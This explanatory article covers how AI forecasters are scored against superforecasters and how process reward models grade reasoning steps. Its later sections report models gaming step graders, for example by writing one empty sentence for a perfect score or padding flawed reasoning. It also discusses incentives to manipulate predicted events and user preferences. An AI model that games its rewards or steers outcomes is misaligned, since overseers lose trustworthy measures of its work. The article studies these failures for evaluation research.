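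Shared questions are also impractical for comparing a model released this year with people who forecast in 2024. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that has to make such comparisons. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, asks 500 questions about future events every two weeks. Half are market questions, from platforms where people bet on or predict events. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and counts of riots.

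The institute's adjusted score for each question is

Brier score − difficulty + average difficulty.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes two ways to estimate the difficulty of a forecasting question. For market questions, the estimate is the market's own Brier score. For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together. A forecaster can't change the market's score, so subtracting it from the forecaster's own score leaves the incentive for honesty intact.

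Since March 2026 the leaderboard has converted the average adjusted score into a Brier Index, (1 − √score) × 100. As Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, perfect foresight scores 100 and always saying 50% scores 50. The human comparison group is 39 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. On 57 market questions, their median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Adding the average difficulty, 0.0769 in August 2026, gives an adjusted score of 0.0596 and an index of 75.6.

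Taking the square root means the index is no longer strictly proper. On a single question, the index equals 100 × (1 − absolute error), which rewards reporting a more extreme probability than one believes. The institute at first called the index strictly proper and corrected this after readers objected. Kučinskas and colleagues calculate that with ten independent questions, each with a 70% chance, the best report is already very close to 70%. The square root doesn't change the ranking, since it is applied after averaging.

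The difficulty adjustment seems to work fairly well. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that in the institute's simulations, rankings by adjusted score correlated with forecasters' true skill at 0.91, compared with 0.64 for the ordinary Brier score. But Dominus also found that the average forecaster does better relative to the market when the market is unsure, so under the adjustment, a forecaster who could choose questions would choose those. ForecastBench prevents this by requiring answers to at least 95% of the questions and filling in the rest as 50%.

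### AI systems and superforecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, retrieves current information and combines the forecasts of several models. The p-value for the hypothesis that it was only as accurate as the superforecasters was 0.41, and the values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. On dataset questions alone, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues had projected that models would match the superforecasters in November 2026.

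The superforecasters made their predictions only once, in July 2024, and the current systems have answered entirely different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing these systems with a fixed human score instead of with superforecasters competing at the same time. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the result, but the institute lists the same limitation and announced a new human round for autumn 2026. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one respondent says that if enough systems take the test, one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

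Metaculus, a forecasting platform, gives professional forecasters and AI systems the same questions, which avoids the problem of comparing scores on different ones. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot led the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, on 20 August 2026 and that AI systems held half of the top ten places. The best AI systems are now about as good as top human forecasters on questions of this kind.

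It is harder to tell how much of this comes from the models' own judgement. On ForecastBench's market questions, tournament entrants can see the market price from ten days before the deadline, and the superforecasters saw it too. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with these prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by copying the price every time. The figures are for August 2026, and "basic models" are those the institute runs itself.

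| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Basic models shown the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Basic models not shown the price (median) | 51.5 |

Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they could have copied. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests, although Cassi AI and the superforecasters came close. Paleka and colleagues recommend making the human forecasts openly available and measuring how much a model improves on them. With this approach, the evaluator learns less about how well the model forecasts when no market exists.

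Index figures from different dates aren't comparable. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The pool of questions had become harder, which raised the average difficulty in the formula.

### Wrong and leaked outcomes

A scoring rule compares a forecast with the outcome that the evaluator records, which may be wrong. Suppose 5% of the records are wrong and a forecaster is 99% sure that an event will happen. The chance that the evaluator records the event as happening is 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05, or 94.1%, so a proper rule rewards a report of 94.1% rather than 99%.

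The effect is largest for the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors most. Paleka and colleagues consider events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, with a share η of the outcomes recorded wrongly. A forecaster who keeps every report between 2η/(1 + 2η) and 1/(1 + 2η) has a lower expected loss than one who reports the true probabilities. With 5% of outcomes recorded wrongly, the best limits are about 9% and 91%. This error rate is realistic, since one project that used a language model with web search to determine outcomes estimated that 1–5% were wrong.

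Evaluators can check outcomes by hand, which takes time. If they knew the error rate and it was the same for every question, they could instead convert each forecast into the probability of the recorded outcome before scoring it. Honest forecasts would then earn the best expected score again. But errors probably cluster in ambiguous questions, so a single correction won't work for every question.

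A proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when outcomes have leaked, but it then tests memory instead of forecasting. The problem arises in backtesting, where an evaluator asks a model to pretend it is at a past date and predict events that have since happened. A model can also deduce some answers just from knowing that the question has been resolved. For example, a question written in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows in 2025 that the question already has an answer can deduce that it is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another were trivial for this reason.

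Questions generated from news reports also leak their answers, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. One dataset includes a question about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would ask that beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from this dataset, without giving it any news. It answered up to 80% of the four-option questions correctly, compared with 25% by chance.

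Search engines also leak later information. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and excluded pages from December 2018 onwards, the results featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the pandemic. The pages may have been old, but the ranking probably reflected later interest. A model's stated training cutoff isn't a firm boundary either. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023, but when told that it was November, the model gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. It may have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed a possible meeting by October.

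An evaluator can run a simple search program on a frozen archive of old pages, though the results may be much less useful. It also helps to keep only questions for which every possible answer could already have been confirmed, but this leaves fewer of them. The safest remedy is to ask about the future and wait, as ForecastBench does. New systems appear on its main leaderboard only after 50 days, and questions about the distant future take far longer to resolve.

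### Forecasts that influence events

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy, in an early paper on scoring rules from 1956, explicitly assumed that the forecaster can't influence the event. Forecasts that do influence what they predict are called performative.

Suppose a widely trusted model publishes a probability q that a bank will fail. The forecast affects how many customers withdraw their money, so the true probability becomes 0.2 + 0.6q. The only honest forecast is 50%, because any other would be wrong once published. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call such a forecast a fixed point.

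| Published forecast | Resulting chance of failure | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The honest forecast has the worst possible expected score. The model would score better by forecasting that the bank is certain to fail, which would help cause the failure. The incentive to misreport is weaker when the forecast has less influence on the outcome. If the true probability is 0.3 + 0.2q, where q is the forecast, the honest forecast is 37.5% and the forecast with the best expected score is about 33%.

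Oesterheld and colleagues show that the best-scoring forecast is generally dishonest in such cases. For yes-or-no events, if the forecast's influence is limited, some scoring rules can bring the best-scoring report as close to a fixed point as desired. They prove that this is impossible for more than two outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a similar model and constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate events.

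A simpler remedy is to keep the forecast secret until the outcome is known, but then nobody can use it. *Conditional Forecasts* proposes asking for conditional forecasts, which in this example could be the chance of failure at each level of withdrawals. Only the forecast for the level that occurs can be checked, so an evaluator needs many more cases. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) lists conditional questions among those that AI forecasters have yet to show they can answer well. Benchmark forecasts probably seldom influence events, but forecasts from a system that advises millions of people could.

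### How many questions a comparison needs

Even when all the assumptions hold, a short test can rank two good forecasters in the wrong order. Suppose every event has a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster's probabilities are always off by 10 percentage points and the other's by 15, each too high or too low at random. Their expected Brier scores are 0.21 + 0.10² = 0.22 and 0.21 + 0.15² = 0.2325, a gap of 0.0125.

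On a single question, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of

2√((0.10² + 0.15²) × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.165,

which is 13 times the gap. After 100 independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.0165, still larger than the gap, and the worse forecaster comes out ahead about 22% of the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors. That requires (2.8 × 0.165/0.0125)², or about 1,370 questions. Halving both forecasters' errors would quadruple the number.

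These figures assume both forecasters answer the same questions, which cancels out much of the luck. If they answered different questions of equal difficulty, each would need about 4,700. Correlated questions raise the number further, because 100 questions that depend on one election provide much less information than 100 independent ones.

Cassi AI leads the superforecasters on market questions by one index point, or about 0.005 in adjusted Brier score. The human score is based on only 57 questions, and Dominus calculated a 95% interval for it of about plus or minus 0.017. A new human round on the same questions as the AI systems would make the comparison more precise, but the gap is so small that it might still take thousands of questions to find out which is better.

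## How process supervision grades the steps of an answer

A scoring rule takes the recorded result as given, so a model that stumbles on the right answer gets full credit for being confident in it. Suppose a test asks how much a theatre club keeps if it sells 15 tickets at $8 each and pays a $20 booking fee. A model writes:

1. The club takes in 15 × 8 dollars.
2. 15 × 8 = 110.
3. 110 − 20 = 100, so the club keeps $100.

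The answer is right, because 15 × 8 is 120 and 120 − 20 is 100. But the model made two mistakes that cancel out. Step 2 is $10 too low, and step 3 is $10 too high, since 110 − 20 is 90.

Under outcome supervision, the grader compares only the final answer with the correct one, so it accepts this solution. A grader using process supervision checks each step and rejects the solution at step 2. Mistakes rarely cancel like this, so a model that multiplies and subtracts this badly would fail most similar questions. Counting this solution as a success therefore slightly overstates the model's performance.

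### From step labels to a score

Checking every step by hand is slow, so researchers usually train a process reward model (PRM), a language model that scores each step of a solution. An outcome reward model instead gives the whole solution one score and learns from whether final answers were right.

Training a PRM requires solutions divided into steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained the model that wrote the solutions to put each step on its own line. Some teams also adjust uneven steps. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a checker that joins steps of under 12 tokens to their neighbours, so that each resulting step contains enough to judge.

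People then label the steps. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had labellers mark each step positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for steps that were valid but unhelpful or slightly misleading. The labellers stopped at the first negative step, which simplified the comparison with outcome supervision. It also kept the labelling costs of the two methods similar, because without an easily checked final answer, judging a whole solution means looking for its first mistake.

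The PRM learns to predict these labels. Its training loss is the logarithmic score, so its expected loss is lowest when its probabilities match how likely a labeller is to give each label. Because labellers make mistakes, these probabilities can differ from the probability that a step is correct.

To compare whole solutions, researchers have to combine each solution's step scores into one number, usually the product or the minimum. These methods can rank the same two solutions differently.

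| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.70, 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.90 for each of eight steps | 0.43 | 0.90 |

A has the higher product and B has the higher minimum. If each score is the chance that a step is right given that all the earlier ones were, the product is the chance that the whole solution is right. B is then the riskier solution, because it has eight chances to go wrong. But a PRM may never score even a plainly correct step above 0.98, and twenty such steps would bring the product down to 0.67. The minimum doesn't penalise length in this way, but it ignores every weak step except the worst.

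In Lightman and colleagues' main experiment, it hardly mattered whether a solution was scored by the product of its step scores or by their minimum. Selecting by the product gave a right answer for 78.2% of 500 problems, and selecting by the minimum gave one for 77.6%, a difference of three problems. When they counted neutral steps as negative, the minimum did slightly better.

Researchers can use the combined score to choose among many solutions to the same problem, which they call best-of-N selection. They can also use the step scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The model then receives a reward after each step instead of a single one at the end, which makes it easier to learn which step caused a failure. But a model trained on a PRM's scores can learn to exploit the PRM's flaws, as *VeriGate* (2026) notes and the next section describes.

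### The first two comparisons

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. They trained one version of the model by reinforcement learning from final answers alone, and another to imitate the human-written solutions in the dataset. Imitation counts as process supervision because it teaches every step, although nobody grades the model's own steps.

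Each version generated 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers chose one by majority vote or using a reward model. Human raters then looked for wrong steps in 200 solutions with right answers from each system.

| Training | Method of choosing a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
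| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Process and outcome training led to nearly the same share of wrong answers, but outcome training produced many more wrong steps in solutions that reached the right answer. In one example, the outcome-trained model correctly answered that someone uses 12 face masks every two days, but its steps included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

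The step figures are rough because the raters often disagreed. For the model in the first row, both raters found a mistake in 7.9% of the solutions, but at least one did in 31.7%.

The outcome reward model in the fourth row did almost as well as the PRM, although it had learned only from final answers. Its step scores matched human step labels 85% of the time but its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a reward model than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics problems, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

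Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, taken from the MATH set of competition questions, and far more labels. Their models were based on GPT-4. They collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions and released them as PRM800K, which other researchers still use. The 78.2% above comes from taking the solution the PRM scored highest out of 1,860 for each problem. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions.

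MATH problems circulate online, so the models may have seen some of them in training. The researchers therefore also tested the methods on 234 questions from exams newer than GPT-4's training data. Choosing among 100 solutions per question, the PRM picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for the majority vote.

This was not quite a fair contest, because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. To save effort, the labellers had mostly seen solutions with wrong answers that an earlier PRM had rated highly. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment with the large PRM in place of the human labellers. They trained small reward models on identical solutions, with one of three kinds of label:

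- whether the final answer was right
- whether every step was right
- which steps were right, up to the first mistake.

Each kind of label produced a better reward model than the one before it. The second kind stops training from rewarding lucky solutions like the one about the tickets. The third also gives the location of the mistake, which the reward model would otherwise have to infer.

Lightman and colleagues think the two studies differ because of scale. In their data, a small amount of process supervision works about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 solutions. Later results suggest that process supervision isn't guaranteed to give better final answers even with plenty of labels. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared two 72-billion-parameter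 reward models from Alibaba's Qwen team on seven sets of problems. Choosing among eight solutions, the PRM averaged 69.3% right answers and the outcome reward model 68.9%. But the PRM was far better at finding wrong steps, and that advantage is more consistent across these studies.

### Labels from completing the solution

Human step labels are expensive, especially for problems that few people can solve. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) automates the labelling. For each step, a language model called the completer finishes the solution several times from that step, and a program checks the final answers. A hard label marks the step as good if at least one completion reaches the right answer, while a soft label is the share of completions that do.

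A PRM trained on these labels chose among 256 solutions that DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model wrote for each of 500 MATH problems. Its choices were correct on 47.0% of the problems, compared with 45.3% for an outcome reward model and 45.4% for a majority vote. Using a PRM as the reward in training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while using an outcome reward model raised it to 31.3%.

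But these labels measure the chance of reaching the right answer from a step, which can be above zero even when the step is wrong. Suppose the completer takes over after "15 × 8 = 110" and still reaches $100 in 10% of attempts, by noticing the mistake or by making another that cancels it. With eight completions, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so the wrong step will probably get a good label. A correct step will get a bad label 43% of the time if the completer reaches the right answer from there in only 10% of attempts.

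More completions don't solve this problem for hard labels. Math-Shepherd compared hard labels with manual labels for 160 steps from GSM8K and found that they agreed 86% of the time with four completions per step. Agreement fell with more completions, probably because more wrong steps had a completion that reached the right answer by luck.

The difference between promise and correctness also affects how to combine the step scores. Suppose a problem is hard enough that the chance of reaching the right answer stays at 50% throughout an eight-step solution. Multiplying the scores gives 0.4%, because it counts the same uncertainty eight times. Zhang and colleagues found that for PRMs trained on completions, the last step's score works better than the product or the minimum. Since the last step usually contains the answer, using its score is close to outcome grading.

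Formal proof tools offer a cheaper way to label steps as correct or incorrect, at least when someone can translate the steps into formal language. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) mentions FOVER, a method that uses such tools to label each step.

### ProcessBench

Best-of-N selection is a poor test of a PRM because it checks only whether the chosen answer is right. A PRM gains nothing by rejecting solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps, and may lose points. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests whether a grader can find mistakes. For each of 3,400 step-by-step solutions by twelve open models, the grader has to identify the first wrong step or indicate that there is none. Later steps don't count because it is unclear what counts as right after a mistake. If step 3 of the ticket solution had read "110 − 20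 = 90", the subtraction would have been correct but the number it started from would have been wrong.

Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the mistakes. Up to five experts reviewed each solution, and the team discarded about 30% of the solutions because fewer than three experts agreed. Even on the solutions the team kept, experts often disagreed at first. For Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, the first three experts agreed on where the mistake was in only 48% of the faulty solutions.

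The annotations show that lucky answers become more common as problems get harder.

| Source of the problems | Right-answer solutions with a wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% |
| MATH | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% |

Uesato and colleagues' observation that wrong steps seldom lead to right answers therefore seems to hold for school problems but not olympiad problems. The solutions came from models dating from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may be quite different for current models. Some of the wrong steps are gaps in the argument, such as a missing condition or justification, that don't change the result.

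ProcessBench scores a grader by F1, the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a grader that approves everything scores zero. One process reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels came close to doing this on Omni-MATH. It recognised 95% of the correct solutions but found the mistake in only 4% of the faulty ones, which gave it an F1 of 7.7.

Zhang and colleagues trained three PRMs of the same size on labels from different sources and tested them both ways.

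| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Right answers, best of eight | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Another language model's judgement | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The label sources rank in opposite orders on the two tests. The differences in right answers are too small to mean much, and a plain majority vote, at 66.2%, did better than all three PRMs. But human labels were clearly best for finding mistakes, even though they covered less than a third as many solutions.

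Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions in which the completions and the language model identified the same step as the first mistake. This removed about 60% of the data but worked better than using completions alone. Their final PRMs, trained on a larger set filtered in the same way, scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion.

ProcessBench includes 521 solutions in which the answer is right but a step is wrong, like the one about the tickets. The 72-billion-parameter PRM found the first wrong step in about 66% of them. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found it in about 4%, because it had learned to predict whether a solution reaches the right answer, as all of these do.

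### Graders that write critiques

The PRMs described so far output a number for each step without giving reasons, whereas a generative grader writes out its reasoning about the step before giving a verdict. When ProcessBench appeared, ordinary language models prompted to criticise the solutions did better than the existing PRMs. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9, well above even the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues released a month later. Other reasoning models have long since overtaken it, so current models probably find mistakes even more reliably.

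Smaller models are less dependable graders without extra training. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, found that changing a few words of the instructions could shift a model's F1 by 3 or 4 points. Some models solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the given solution, and others repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

To correct this, the researchers had a reasoning model write many critiques of solutions from PRM800K. They kept 1,000 whose verdicts matched the human label on every step, and trained the graders on them. These critiques drew on only about 8,000 step labels, but the resulting grader beat a conventional PRM trained on 712,000 labels by up to 8 points on ProcessBench. It also did better at choosing answers to physics questions and programming tasks, although it was trained only on mathematics. However,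 the grader takes more computation to run because it typically writes between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens per solution.

In *GenPRM* (2025), the grader also writes and runs a program to check each step. A 7-billion-parameter version, trained on 23,000 examples and given several attempts at each judgement, beat Zhang and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter PRM on ProcessBench.

It is less clear how far researchers can do without step labels. *FreePRM* (2025) reports an F1 of 53.0 for a grader trained without any, close to the 56.5 for one trained on human labels. But in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a grader trained on pseudo-labels, automatic guesses at the step labels, scored very low. The best grader in that comparison was one of Zhang and colleagues' PRMs, which was more than a year and a half old by then and had been trained on far more step labels than the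 others.

A grader can reach a correct verdict by luck. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a grader that correctly identified step 2 of a problem about handshakes as the mistake, but then changed the answer to 22 when the correct answer was 12. ProcessBench would give it full marks. The researchers therefore also required the grader's correction to lead to a valid solution. Khalifa and colleagues' filter has the same weakness as ProcessBench, since it compares verdicts and not the reasons for them, and they acknowledge that some of the critiques they kept may be unsound.

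### Should developers supervise process in general?

In mathematics, an evaluator can check the final answer. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022), from the AI research organisation Ought, makes a broader case for process supervision, based on tasks where checking the outcome is difficult or impossible. Nobody can wait thirty years to find out whether a model's advice on vaccine policy was good, but people can often judge whether work follows a sound method. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood each part of the plan, although no one had launched a telescope like it before.

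Stuhlmüller and Byun propose dividing long tasks into short ones that people understand, and training AI systems on each part separately. For example, to find out whether iron supplements are worth taking, a system would search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discard the weak ones and summarise the rest.

Their second argument is that a system trained on outcomes learns to do whatever raises the outcome measure, and a sufficiently capable one may find it easier to tamper with the measure than to do the work. If people approve each part of the work because it makes sense, the system has no final measure to tamper with. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained on users' overall satisfaction. It could learn to steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action on its merits, later changes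 in their preferences don't affect the ratings, so training doesn't encourage the assistant to change those preferences.

Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that the history of machine learning is evidence against their position, because systems trained end to end on results replaced image-recognition and language-processing systems built from parts that people had designed. They also concede that a developer can almost always improve any single measure by training the whole system on it, which gradually makes the parts harder to understand. Training has since largely gone the way they feared, with most reasoning models learning from a program that checks their final answers.

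Lightman and colleagues were more hopeful. In their experiments, the PRM both favoured sound reasoning and found more right answers. This made the alignment tax, safety researchers' term for the performance a developer gives up for a safer method, negative. Lightman and colleagues say nobody knows how far this extends beyond mathematics.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, expects the tax to be very high for advanced AI. Byrnes mainly discusses a version, now known as MONA, that was proposed by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI strategy. In this version, a supervisor judges each proposed action before anyone carries it out, and the AI never learns from the results. Byrnes agrees that this would keep training from rewarding an AI for gaining power in the real world, but gives three reasons to doubt that such an AI could accomplish much.

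The supervisor often lacks the context to judge a step. Suppose an AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent question, but the supervisor can't tell without knowing the design almost as well as the AI does. The supervisor also has to be able to pick the one useful question out of a thousand or a million that look just as sensible, because the AI chooses steps only by how the supervisor will judge them.

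Byrnes also thinks the AI would be bad at gathering information, because the value of finding something out is hard to explain to someone who hasn't been working on the problem. And it couldn't act on insights its supervisors don't share. The standard example is move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. Expert players said their teachers would have slapped their wrists for moves like AlphaGo's.

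Byrnes has a separate worry about safety. Approving the steps an AI writes down is safe only if they show what it is really doing, and they may not. Uesato and colleagues likewise caution that a model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect its internal reasoning. Byrnes's argument rests on particular assumptions about how advanced AI will work, and Byrnes admits there may be good replies to it.

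The objections about capability apply less to testing than to training. An evaluator who grades finished work only has to find faults in it, not guide the model to the best step out of a million, and can look at the result as well as the steps. Lack of context remains a problem, because a grader who doesn't understand the aeroplane may mark a good question as pointless or miss a bad one.

Uesato and colleagues suggest grading outcomes where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and grading the process elsewhere. In Go, the final score settles who won, so nobody needs to grade each move. The automatic tests for the coding agent in the first section were not such a measure, because they accepted repairs that left the bug in place.

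## When models learn to satisfy the step grader

A model can learn to raise its scores from a process reward model (PRM) without reasoning any better, because the PRM has learned from a limited set of labelled solutions and reduces each step to a single number. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a flawed grader can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. Training then favours whichever is easier for the model to write.

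The risk is greater when the PRM supplies the training reward than when it ranks finished solutions, because the model can drift towards text unlike anything in the PRM's training data. Zheng and colleagues warn in their survey of PRMs that a PRM with high accuracy on a fixed test set can fail badly under these conditions.

### Training on step scores alone

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024 problems, with a PRM's score as the only reward. They ran the training once with a Skywork PRM and once with the 7-billion-parameter PRM by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues described in the previous section, here called the Qwen PRM.

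| | Skywork PRM | Qwen PRM |
|---|---|---|
| What a step score estimates | Chance of reaching the right answer | Whether the step is correct |
| Score for the whole solution | Last step's score | Lowest step score |
| Reward in training | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Reached 1.0 within 100 training steps |
| Accuracy in training | At most 3–4% | Fell to 0% |
| What the model learned to write | Elaborate but flawed reasoning | One empty sentence |

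The empty sentence was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." It makes no mathematical claim, so it contains no wrong step and earns a perfect score. The Qwen PRM had this weakness even though it is good at finding mistakes. It scores 73.5 on ProcessBench, about twice the Skywork PRM's 36.4.

To measure how much of the gain in Skywork PRM scores came from style, the researchers had a language model reword the solutions without changing the mathematics. On AIME 2025 problems, which the small model hadn't trained on, the average score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after. Rewording lowered it to 0.472, so style accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% isn't evidence of better reasoning either, since accuracy on the training problems had barely moved.

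In a test with a larger Skywork PRM, the same kind of rewording lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by only about 0.02 on average. Style can therefore seem to have little effect on a PRM's scores until a model trains against that PRM.

The small size of the trained model limits what the experiment shows. *VeriGate* trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on easier problems with an ordinary answer check, and the model still solved none of the AIME 2024 problems. Accuracy therefore had little room to rise under any reward. Tiwari and colleagues show that PRM scores can climb while a model learns nothing useful, but a model that could already solve some of the problems might have done better.

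In another test, which involved no training, they paired solutions with the wrong question. For example, a solution about how far Jeff walks to work might appear under a question about the length of a red rope. A good grader would score such a solution near zero, but the average score fell by only 0.32 with the Qwen PRM and 0.20 with the larger Skywork PRM. The paper's text describes Skywork as reliably penalising the mismatch and Qwen as largely missing it, which doesn't fit these averages. Either way, at least one of the PRMs often gave high scores to solutions to a different problem. Removing the question lowered the Qwen PRM's score by only 0.07, which suggests that its scores depend mostly on whether the steps are sound in themselves.

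### Why DeepSeek trained R1 without a PRM

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains why DeepSeek trained its R1 model on reasoning tasks without a learned grader for either steps or outcomes. The company had observed that models learn to game such graders during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the grader to keep up takes a lot of computing power and complicates the training procedure. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek had tried PRMs early in the project and gave two more reasons for dropping them: it is hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

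DeepSeek instead rewarded the model for correct final answers, which a program checked, and for following a simple output format. With this reward alone, an early version called R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024. R1-Zero started from a far stronger model than the one Tiwari and colleagues used, so the two results don't show how well it would have done with a PRM instead. DeepSeek also suspected that imposing human patterns of reasoning would stop the model from finding better ones.

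The company did use learned graders for requests such as writing tasks, where no program can check the answer. But it limited rewards based on human preferences to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps in the final stage, because it found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking.

The survey by Zheng and colleagues also rates outcome graders as the hardest to game, because they can rely on known right answers, and warns that step graders encourage padding. Its numerical evidence for padding is weak. By the survey's measure, the length of steps in PRM800K varies more than the length of whole solutions, but this doesn't show that models exploit the difference. The stronger argument is that a program that checks the final answer against a known one will reject a wrong answer however well the solution is written.

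Outcome checks still reward lucky guesses. According to the survey, hand-written rules are also the easiest kind of reward to game when the rules are wrong, for example when tests accept code that still contains the original bug. Replacing a step grader with an answer check is therefore a clear improvement only when the check is sound.

Wang and colleagues note that penalising bad reasoning, as step graders do, can also make a model's visible reasoning less informative to readers.

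### Using step grades only when every answer is wrong

Checking only answers gives a model little to learn from on hard problems. The usual training algorithm compares a group of answers to the same problem, so the model learns nothing when they are all wrong. If each of eight answers has a 5% chance of being right, all eight are wrong 66% of the time (0.95⁸). At the start of training in *VeriGate*, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had no right answers on 46% of MATH problems and 83% of problems in a harder set.

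*VeriGate*, published in May 2026, uses the PRM only for these problems. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, the answer check alone determines the reward. If all the answers are wrong, each step's credit is its own PRM score plus the scores of all later steps in that solution. The algorithm then compares this credit with the group average.

The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen model on mathematics problems, using the same Qwen PRM that had rewarded the empty sentence. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks, calculated from the published results.

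| Training reward | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| PRM only, product of step scores | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| Product of step scores, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7% | not tested |
| VeriGate's step credit on every problem | 21.7% | not tested |
| VeriGate | 27.8% | 43.6% |

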